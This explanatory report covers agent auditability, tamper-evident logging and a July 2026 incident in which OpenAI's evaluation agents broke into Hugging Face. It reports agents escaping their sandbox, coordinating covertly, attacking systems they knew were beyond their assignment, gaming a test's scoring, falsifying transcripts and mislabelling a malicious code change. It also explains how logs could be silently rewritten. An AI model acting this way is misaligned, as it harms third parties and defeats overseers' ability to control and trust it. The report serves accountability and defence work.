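# Making autonomous AI agents auditable and assigning responsibility for what they do

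## What has to be known before anyone can answer for an agent's act

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or making payments. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still decides what to do with it, but an agent may already have acted on the wrong answer, often without anyone approving that step. If the action causes harm, someone has to find out what happened and on whose authority before deciding which person or organisation should answer for it.

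*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses an office agent as its running example. The agent reads a company's customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it for an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Suppose the recipient is an outsider and the email contained other customers' confidential data. The *developer* trained the model inside the agent. The *vendor*, often the same company, hosts that model and sells access to it. The *operator* set up the agent and runs it. Here the operator is the employer, whose IT department connected the agent to the customer database and the mail server. The *principal* is whoever the agent acts for, in this case the employee who asked for the email and, ultimately, the employer. The customers whose data was disclosed are affected third parties, who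 never dealt with the agent and may not know it exists.

Researchers deliberately produced a very similar leak in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). They planted personal data in the routine correspondence of an agent's owner, then had someone else ask for the emails indirectly. The agent disclosed a Social Security number and a bank account number. Cyberhaven, a data-security company with an interest in the result, found that agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026).

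Something similar happened at Meta in March 2026. According to DigiconAsia, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, another engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it, and the agent published its answer without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and sensitive company and user data became visible to staff without clearance. The incident lasted about two hours, according to Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*. Anyone assigning responsibility would need to know whether the agent or an engineer exposed the data, and the two accounts differ on this. DigiconAsia reports that the agent reconfigured the access controls, while Knowles reports that the agent gave faulty guidance and an engineer exposed the data.

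### Being a cause, being at fault, having to pay

"Responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about AI often shift from one to another. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate these meanings in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the broadest. An actor has it by being a cause of the harm, though not necessarily the main one. The suggested test is whether the actor's contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed to produce the harm. In the office case, many people pass that test, and so does the agent. The IT department gave one agent access to both the customer database and outgoing mail. The employee may have worded the request loosely, and the developer may have trained a model that is careless about what it copies into a message.

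Moral responsibility also requires that the actor could have chosen otherwise and was in a position to foresee the consequences. To be fairly blamed, the actor must also have fallen short of a duty or an ordinary standard of care. Inside an organisation, many of those duties come with a job. A manager who was supposed to review the agent's permissions and skipped the review may be at fault without ever having seen the email. An employee who clicked "approve" on it might be less at fault if it was the fortieth approval of the afternoon. The agent itself is not a candidate for blame. Porter and colleagues treat AI systems as non-voluntary actors, which cannot choose not to act as they do, and no legal system recognises them as persons.

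Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it has its own conditions. For negligence in common-law countries, the defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, the breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must lie within the scope of the duty. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, points out that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible who contributed nothing causally. The two statements are compatible as long as the causing may be somebody else's: an employee's carelessness causes the leak, and the employer pays. So in the office case an agent can cause the harm, a manager can be at fault and the company can owe the money. (Laws of strict liability drop the question of fault, and some philosophers think certain harms leave a responsibility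 gap, with no human who can fairly be blamed.)

Without good evidence, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the event. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. Writers on the subject call a person in that position a "liability sink" or, where the burden is moral, a "moral crumple zone". The employee who approved the email could well end up in the same position.

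The opposite also happens, when each party blames the others. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the company running the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to buy, and even the airline could have insisted on human consent. The paper proposes that at least one human or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. This principle does not specify which entity, and deciding that requires knowing what each party did.

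### Five things a record must supply

OpenAI published the paper by Shavit and colleagues in 2023, and much of the later work on agents and accountability starts from its list of practices. These include a ledger of the agent's actions for the user to read, a second AI system that monitors the first, and a unique identifier for each running agent that can be traced to its user, rather like a business registration. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) developed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs in more detail. (Both papers use "deployer" for what may be the vendor or the operator, and "user" for roughly the principal.) The aim was visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The paper did not urge immediate adoption. If agents do much of what people used to do for themselves, a log of the agent's activity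 is close to a log of the person's, and vendors were already promising some business customers that they would keep no logs.

A year later *Governing AI Agents* (2025) noted that visibility into AI agents remained limited, even though developers can build them to record their own activity automatically and in detail, which human agents do not do. Nian and colleagues try to specify what such records would have to contain, and they distinguish three terms. *Accountability* is the goal, reached when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. *Auditability* is the property that makes this possible. A system has it if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence, even if nobody has ever audited it. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour and judging it.

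An audit, on this account, should end in a verdict with five parts,

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma),$$

where $s$ is the action in question, $c$ the context in which it occurred, $\nu$ the finding (comply or violate), $r$ the responsible component or chain of components, and $\sigma$ whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on a separate condition. The easiest way to see why is to take the conditions away from the office agent one at a time.

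Suppose an audit record lists a database query and a sent email, with times, but omits the query's arguments, the rows it returned and the text of the message. The record includes every action but not enough detail to reconstruct any of them. Nian and colleagues call the ability to do so *action recoverability* and measure it in two ways: the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record, and the average share of necessary fields preserved for those actions. This log would score 1 on the first measure and close to 0 on the second. The recipient's copy of the email helps, but it doesn't show which other customers' records the agent retrieved. Logging the full message would create another copy of the confidential data. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with data-protection law but do not resolve it.

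Suppose the record has every field, but only for the steps that succeeded. The auditor sees the query and the email, but not the earlier draft that a policy check blocked, the retry with altered wording, or the person who approved the second version. An ordinary run then looks identical to one that worked around a control. This failure of *lifecycle coverage* is hard to measure, because a record with no approval step may mean that nobody approved the email or that nobody logged the approval.

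*Policy checkability* can fail even when the record covers the whole run. Suppose a company forbids agents to send external messages after accessing customer records unless a redaction step comes in between. If the record does not mark which data counted as customer records, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to decide a rule $\pi$. A short proof shows that if one of those fields is absent from every relevant step in the record $\mathcal{L}$, then $\pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$, undecidable, however many events the log contains. Whoever designs the log format therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, which rules anybody can enforce later. The framework covers only structural rules like this one. It does not cover whether the wording of the email would let an outsider identify a customer, which is arguably what everyone most wants to know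 in the office case.

For *responsibility attribution*, suppose the employee's agent hands the task to a second agent, which loads a third-party skill (a package of instructions and code for a particular job), and the skill sends the email. Only the second agent appears in the record. The auditor can establish what happened and that it broke the rule, but not who started it. Nian and colleagues want the record to trace the chain from the immediate executor back to the originating principal. This covers less than the term suggests, because it leaves out the developer and the manager who skipped the permissions review. Even a complete chain is mainly evidence about causes, and people still have to argue from it about fault and liability.

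The last condition is *evidence integrity*. A record may meet the other four conditions but be stored in a database table that the company's own administrators can edit. Someone could have added the approval entry the morning after the complaint, rather than the minute before the email went out, without leaving a gap in the record. Because this possibility casts doubt on every other entry too, the paper treats integrity as the foundation of the other four conditions. Its scale of protection runs from none, through append-only storage, to entries that are cryptographically linked or signed so that tampering can be detected.

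### Before, during and after the run

No one can collect all of this evidence at once. Before deployment, an inspector can read the office agent's code and configuration and notice that the email skill writes no structured log, or that the customer query has no place for a human approval. Such gaps are easy to fix at that stage. But the inspector can see only what the agent could do. Chan and colleagues described a similar limit for testing in general: users and operators later connect an agent to new tools and prompt it in new ways that no earlier test accounts for.

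Scanners are also noisy. Nian and colleagues report 617 security findings across six prominent open-source agent projects and take them as a sign that the foundations of auditability are weak, but only 134 were in the highest confidence tier. When they scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automated triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a less direct but more careful test in *CatchBench*, a benchmark from a group that overlaps with Nian's. The task was to identify which declared capabilities in 1,187 agent configurations exceeded what the agent's task needed. A rule-based scanner scored 0.654 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, compared with 0.601 for flagging every capability.

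During the run, evidence depends on the harness, the code that executes between calls to the model, carrying out tool calls and assembling what the model reads next. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the harness as the place where audit evidence is "produced or lost". A control at this point can hold the email back, refer the decision to a person, and record the decision as it happens, none of which is possible earlier or later. But it has to judge an unfinished run, using only what passes through its own system. Chan and colleagues therefore thought real-time monitoring best suited to breaches of clear rules. Early signs of failure have been faint in tests so far. Zhao and colleagues tested methods for telling failing runs from successful ones on 660 recorded runs of simulated customer-service tasks. None reached 0.70 at any stage, on a scale where guessing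 gives 0.5. Scores were better on software tasks, but there the failed runs were shorter, and run length alone gave 0.794 a quarter of the way through.

After the act, the investigator knows that the recipient has complained, which nobody knew before. This is also the only point at which someone can combine what the company, the vendor, the outside service and the mail provider each hold. But the investigator cannot restore a field that no one recorded, and signing the log now does not prove that it was unaltered before it was signed. If the audit fails, it may be hard to tell why, because a sparse record and a weak method produce the same poor score, as Zhao and colleagues observe.

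Nian and colleagues conclude that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". Part of the claim is true by definition, since they count accountability as achievable only when an auditor can reach the verdict from the record alone. The claim is less obvious if accountability means that a person or organisation has to answer for the harm. The recipient has the email, and the sender's address identifies the company. A regulator might need little more than that to penalise the company. But the email would not show whether somebody approved it or whether the agent had got round a control, so the regulator could penalise the company without finding out who could prevent the next leak.

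The paper's evidence does not settle the claim. It comes from separate studies that used the group's own tools on open-source systems, and it includes no audit of a deployed agent from complaint to verdict. Real incidents are a better test. They would cast doubt on the claim if investigators could trace an agent's act and establish who should answer for it without the operator's records, and support it if investigators failed because nobody had logged a field they needed.

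## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: how the agents' operator was identified

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into some of its servers. The company said it did not know which model was behind the attack. On 21 July OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been running them through an internal security test, in an environment it had meant to seal off from the internet.

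OpenAI had trained the models, hosted them and set the agents their task. It was the developer, vendor and operator, and the agents had no other principal, so nobody had to divide responsibility among several companies. The difficulty was *agent attribution*, which means linking an agent's observed act to the operator or account behind it. For about a week, two companies each held part of the evidence for that link without realising it.

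### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real security signals from noise. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

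Hugging Face could see that the intruder had taken many thousands of small actions on its servers from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (temporary, isolated computing environments). The agents seemed to run on a harness built for security research, which was close to the truth. The model was harder to identify. The company considered two possibilities, both wrong: a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules, or an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it without a vendor. The difference matters to an investigator because a vendor may have logs and an account name, whereas whoever runs an open-weight model may hold the only record of its use.

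The log of the intruder's actions contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face used AI agents to read it all, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

Hugging Face had first tried leading models hosted by commercial vendors, but the vendors' safety filters blocked its requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. It advised other defenders to choose and vet such a model before they need one. It added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, though in July those measures had delayed its investigation without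 stopping the intruder.

In a later technical timeline, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 recovered actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. It reconstructed them from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. A victim could therefore recover much of what the agents did to it without access to the operator's records, but those actions did not reveal who had started the agents or why.

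### How the two investigations met

OpenAI received warnings before the intrusion. The agents that entered Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, before these runs began, and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. Responders traced a monitoring alert from 27 June to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving each other notes in an internal software store, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

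On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had caused the store to fail, responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and blocked the weaknesses they knew of. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance at that time, although responders had identified it about a week earlier. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

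OpenAI also kept transcripts of the agents' runs, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. It ran the evaluation without the automatic review it applies to its public products, and it now believes its production safeguards would have flagged the behaviour. The case fits Nian and colleagues' distinction between auditability and auditing well, because much of the evidence existed but nobody was examining it closely enough.

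On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, about unusual requests involving identities and permissions on its research systems. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. The agents had triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI treats as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. Without that attack, OpenAI would not have received this alert, and it is hard to say when it would have started looking.

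OpenAI's security staff followed up the alert and traced it to an account where the agents had been storing files, at an outside service that the company's report calls only "Organization 1". On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face again. This time the two companies compared evidence, and three things matched. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its own investigators had found that the intruder had taken them. Its investigation had also turned up the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's internal software store and the account at Organization 1.

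The matching credentials were the weakest evidence that both companies were looking at the same intruder. Unrelated intruders can hold the same stolen credential, and OpenAI's agents had found some of theirs exposed on the public internet. The matching account was better evidence, but alone it would have led to the wrong person, because it belonged to a user of the outside service whose credential the agents had picked up. Only the hostname pointed to OpenAI. Hugging Face had the hostname but learned only that week that OpenAI was responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The hostname presumably meant little to anyone outside OpenAI.

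Once the two companies compared their evidence, they found the match in less than a day. They did not need canary tracing, in which a defender plants a distinctive string for the agent to read and a vendor searches its logs for it. But they did need OpenAI to contact Hugging Face. A legal duty to report would have helped only once OpenAI knew it had something to report. An operator with something to hide might have stayed silent, leaving Hugging Face with an excellent record of the attack but no operator to attribute it to. This case suggests that outsiders can establish what an agent did without the operator's records, but may not be able to tell whose agent it was.

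### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then let two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, which made six days in all. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

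The parties agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the evaluation had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that finds only the signs the searcher already knows to look for. After the investigators noted that their data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected simply by whether the agent had touched the main message board. Some were already in the first set, so the total came to about 1,300. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (word fragments that models read and write). The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages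 and files from the board.

To check how much their transcripts missed, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched for the action that produced each one. From this sample, METR estimates that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. Parts of many runs were missing, so the investigators estimated that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of that activity.

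The investigators found from the transcripts that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack, whereas Hugging Face had described a single autonomous agent. They concluded from the agents' reasoning that the main aim was to learn how the test was scored. Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had said the goal was to steal test solutions. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they were looking for another way to pass. They also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but joined in anyway. It would be very hard to learn any of this from Hugging Face's server logs.

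Three people could not read so much text in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Safety filters interfered at first, as they had for Hugging Face, but this time OpenAI was on hand to switch them off. The reading cost about $400,000 in usage credits, which OpenAI provided free.

The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR acknowledges that some of it was flawed. One reader missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to private Hugging Face code, and gave the change an innocuous but inaccurate description. The AI reader's write-up did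 not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The investigators noticed no outright lying by the readers, but they are not confident that they would have caught it.

In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2026), treated the investigation as a real-world test of the idea that AI will help people against rogue AI, and judged that the idea "came up short". The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Hugging Face had a better experience with AI, but sorting recorded commands into a timeline is easier than judging motives, and the company published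 no error rate.

The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. This is a reason to keep records of agents' actions where those agents cannot alter them.

### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned remedies. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than a hundred. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the structure,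 emphasis and tone in response.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI criticised the arrangement in the *Guardian*, saying that the only people known to have examined the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent" (quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*). Other critics refused to call the investigation independent, arguing that a company has power over its investigators, however honest they are, if it chooses the questions, edits the answers and decides whether to invite them back. One objection was that the agents had begun to coordinate before the period under study, so the investigators should have insisted on seeing how that started or withdrawn.

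In their defence, the investigators point out that they took no payment, and that OpenAI gave them much more data than they began with and answered their questions openly. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The investigators think it very valuable to bring outsiders in early, and METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent". In a footnote, they acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

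The footnote largely concedes the critics' point about pressure. That does not make the findings wrong, and several of them were unwelcome to OpenAI, including the number of agents involved and the falsified transcripts. The report is probably reliable, within the limits it states, on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The more serious problem is that the investigators could not take up who advised on 27 June that the run could continue, what that person knew, and why cyber evaluations restarted two days after responders had found a compromised system. Anyone deciding whether OpenAI was at fault would want to know these things. The public has OpenAI's account of those decisions, which the investigators did not see before publication and had no mandate to confirm.

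### What investigators would need

METR had already proposed a more thorough approach. The Decoder reported in July that METR wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. METR had reason to expect more incidents, because its May report had documented 44 at major developers.

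A full investigation of the kind METR describes would first establish the scope and character of the misbehaviour: which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the root cause, such as training runs that rewarded similar conduct, and assess whether the developer's remedies would address it. Investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

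The July investigation was narrow. It did not cover whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have gone further.

A more detailed list of evidence was available a year before the intrusion. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from the study of human error in aviation, where investigators follow a chain of causes back from the final mistake. (Alan Chan also led the earlier work on visibility into AI agents.) For an agent, the chain runs through the way its developers trained and built it, the task, tools and information it had on the day, and the point at which it overlooked something, misunderstood it or chose badly. To test explanations of these kinds, investigators need three groups of evidence:

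- **Activity logs:** the prompts, the outside information the agent received, its reasoning and actions, and metadata such as timestamps and identifiers.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact version and settings, a history of changes, and in severe cases access to the model itself, so that investigators can re-run the incident.
- **Tool information:** what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent gained access to it, and the tool's state before, during and after use.

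Ezell and colleagues propose including the less sensitive items in every incident report. Developers and deployers would keep the rest and give it to investigators on request.

Of the items on this list, the July case did best on activity logs. The investigators had the agents' instructions and unedited reasoning, which public incident databases almost never contain, but they lacked the time of each action. OpenAI told them that it could not reconstruct these times with the time and computing power available, though it retrieved exact times for 20 actions so that they could check their own estimates. Hugging Face's record gives times to the minute, but investigators also need times for the agents' actions to connect an agent's reasoning with what happened on a Hugging Face server.

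The investigation was weakest on system access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI had stopped all use of it on 25 July, four days before the parties agreed on the questions. This was a sensible precaution after the intrusion, but it prevented anyone outside the company from trying to reproduce the behaviour. OpenAI reports that it has kept the model in restricted storage, so a later investigator with enough authority could still ask for it. The company also redacted some details of how it had trained the model.

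The evidence on tools was partial. OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but cannot rule it out. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software store. OpenAI told them it also erased the earlier messages then. But according to OpenAI's technical report, responders preserved the old store's storage on 5 July, so some of that evidence may survive.

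The case also exposes two gaps in the list. First, every item has to come from the developer or deployer, and on 16 July Hugging Face did not know whom to ask. Second, the list does not include any record of what staff knew and decided. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model has separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision, and the decisions of 27 June and early July would belong there. METR's proposal comes closer to covering those decisions because it includes staff interviews.

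Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. After a crash, the airline must preserve the wreckage and its records, and the board can subpoena evidence, talk with employees and hire outside experts. According to Common Dreams, the proposed AI investigator would act only on clear triggers, limit its inquiry to the incident and protect certain confidential information. It could have asked OpenAI its own questions and published the answers without OpenAI's redactions.

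Federal investigators would have faced the same mass of transcripts and probably needed AI to read it, although they could have picked a model that had not taken part in the attack. Aviation is also an imperfect comparison because a crash leaves wreckage even if the airline kept poor records, whereas much of what investigators need to know about an agent exists only if the operator logged it.

For now, outsiders have to rely on existing means, such as public hearings and voluntary disclosure. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents on 30 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). METR's president, Chris Painter, did testify, and stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (*Chris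 Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). METR's facts about this incident came from material that OpenAI had agreed to share.

The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the intrusion broke the state's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. It is not asking for damages. OpenAI acknowledges that the breach was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit".

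## Signed records of every tool call

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of their own transcripts. An operator can get better evidence by putting a separate program between the agent and its tools to write the record and make later changes to any entry detectable. *AEGIS* describes a working version, which Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) released as open source. Nian and colleagues, whose group overlaps with theirs, rely on it for their claim that auditable agents are practical.

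### From request to record

To send an email, a language model produces a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, and the surrounding software carries it out. According to Yuan and colleagues, most agent software does this without an independent check. An operator can add such a check, Aegis, by putting two lines into the agent's code. Aegis intercepts each model response that contains a tool call and sends the call to a checking server, the *gateway*, while the agent waits.

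In one of the paper's examples, which resembles the office email, a support agent asks to send a message whose body contains a customer's Social Security number and card number. The gateway first extracts all the text in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting. If it has to stop early, it treats the call as suspicious, because attackers sometimes bury commands deeper than a simple filter looks.

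Next, the gateway compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, including destructive database commands, paths to password files and personal data. The arguments' content counts for more than the tool's name, so renaming a dangerous tool does little to avoid detection. Finally, the gateway checks the call against the operator's own rules, such as a ban on changing the customer database.

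If a call breaks a rule, the gateway blocks it. If it breaks no rule but looks risky, the gateway holds it for a person to decide, and it allows everything else. In the example, the gateway finds the email address, the Social Security number and the card number, rates the risk as high and holds the message, all in 5.9 milliseconds. (The paper's caption describes this email as allowed, but the printed response is "pending".)

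The agent then runs no tools, sends nothing more to the model, and checks for a decision every two seconds. A reviewer sees the tool, the full arguments and the warnings on a dashboard, and chooses Allow or Block. The wait ends after five minutes. Yuan and colleagues do not specify whether the email is then sent, which matters a good deal because a reviewer may be away for longer than that.

Aegis writes an entry whatever the decision. According to Nian and colleagues, each entry contains the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision.

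### Changing the second of three entries

To protect these entries, Aegis uses a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash under SHA-256, the function Aegis uses. In a *hash chain*, the hash $h_i$ of each entry $e_i$ also covers the hash before it:

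$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1}).$$

The first entry has no predecessor, so a fixed value stands in for one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the word "GENESIS" in its hash-chained log.

Suppose a reviewer refuses the office email, but it goes out anyway. The log has three entries (the hashes here are invented, and much shorter than real ones):

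| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, agent reads customer records | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:03, reviewer refuses the email | 7c1e | b802 |
| 3 | 14:05, agent sends the email | b802 | 41fa |

The next morning, after the complaint, someone at the company changes "refuses" to "approves" in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates that entry's hash gets 93d5 instead of b802, so the change is obvious. The editor can replace the stored hash with 93d5, but entry 3 still lists b802 as the previous hash. If the editor corrects that too, the hash of entry 3 changes from 41fa to, say, e60b. Entry 3 is the last in the log, so no later entry contains the old hash, and the altered log passes every internal check.

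Rebuilding a longer chain takes more computing, but the method is the same. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a similar gate built into an operating system, reports that writing one hash-chained record takes about 0.73 microseconds. At that speed, someone could rebuild a million entries in under a second.

The chain is much more useful if an outsider received the hash 41fa before the edit. That hash depends on every entry up to that point, so the outsider can detect a change to any of them without having seen the original log. The outsider can also detect that the final entry is missing. The chain alone does not reveal this, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without entry 3. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain shows whether anyone has truncated the log, but this holds only if the auditor knows where the log ended.

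*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that keeps keys and rules off the agent's machine, acknowledges that if someone with full privileges rewrites the whole log, only a copy of the hash held elsewhere will expose it. The system therefore gives operators the latest hash to keep in write-locked storage or a public append-only register. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes using a blockchain for this purpose. A commercial product described in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) goes further by having an outside witness sign a record of every decision. If the witness is not running at start-up, the agent software does not load any extensions.

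A company that deposits its hash at midnight can rewrite the current day's entries until then. In the office case, the complaint came the next day, so a midnight deposit would have protected the record of the refusal. If the company had discovered the leak itself that afternoon, it would have had several hours to alter the record. Restarts can also leave a gap. In *Governed MCP*, the chain's guarantee covers only the period between one start of the machine and the next, so someone might be able to remove a whole session without breaking the chain of any other.

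### What signatures and trees add

The signer of a digital signature uses a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. Aegis gives each agent its own key and signs the hash of every entry. A database administrator who can edit the log but lacks the private key can therefore no longer rebuild the chain unnoticed. The company will also find it hard to disown an entry with a valid signature, unless it can argue that someone stole the key.

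But the company that runs the gateway normally also controls the signing keys, so signatures give little protection against the party with the strongest reason to alter the log. Someone outside the company still has to hold the latest hash.

A signature protects only the fields it covers. In Yuan and colleagues' sample code, the hash covers an identifier for the entry, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous hash, but not the gateway's decision or the tool's output. In a system built exactly to that sample, someone could later change "block" to "allow" without invalidating any hash or signature. The released software may well cover more, but an auditor should check this before trusting a signed approval.

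Hash chains are also awkward when an outsider needs to verify only one entry. To show that an early entry belongs to a log with a known latest hash, the company has to supply every later entry, or at least a hash of each. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The company hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the *root*, remains. With four entries whose hashes are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the root is

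$$R = H(H(a,b),\,H(c,d)).$$

To prove that the second entry is in the log, the company provides that entry, $a$ and $H(c,d)$. The verifier calculates $b$ from the entry, combines it with $a$, combines the result with $H(c,d)$, and checks that this matches the root the company lodged earlier. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Because the proof contains only hashes of the other entries, a customer can check the entry about her own data without seeing anyone else's.

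These techniques are much older than AI agents. Nian and colleagues credit a 2009 paper on tamper-evident logging by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, and grade the integrity of a log on four levels:

- **Level 0:** nothing protects the entries, so anyone with access can change them undetected.
- **Level 1:** the storage is append-only. Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them together.
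- **Level 2:** a hash chain links the entries, so changing one invalidates the links after it.
- **Level 3:** entries or batches carry digital signatures, which a third party can check without relying on the original system.

Nian and colleagues put Aegis at level 3. Their scale does not account for who holds the signing key or whether anyone outside has the latest hash, which is a serious omission when the operator is the suspect. A level 2 log whose latest hash goes to a regulator every hour gives better protection against its operator than a level 3 log whose hashes and keys stay with the operator.

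### What the measurements cover

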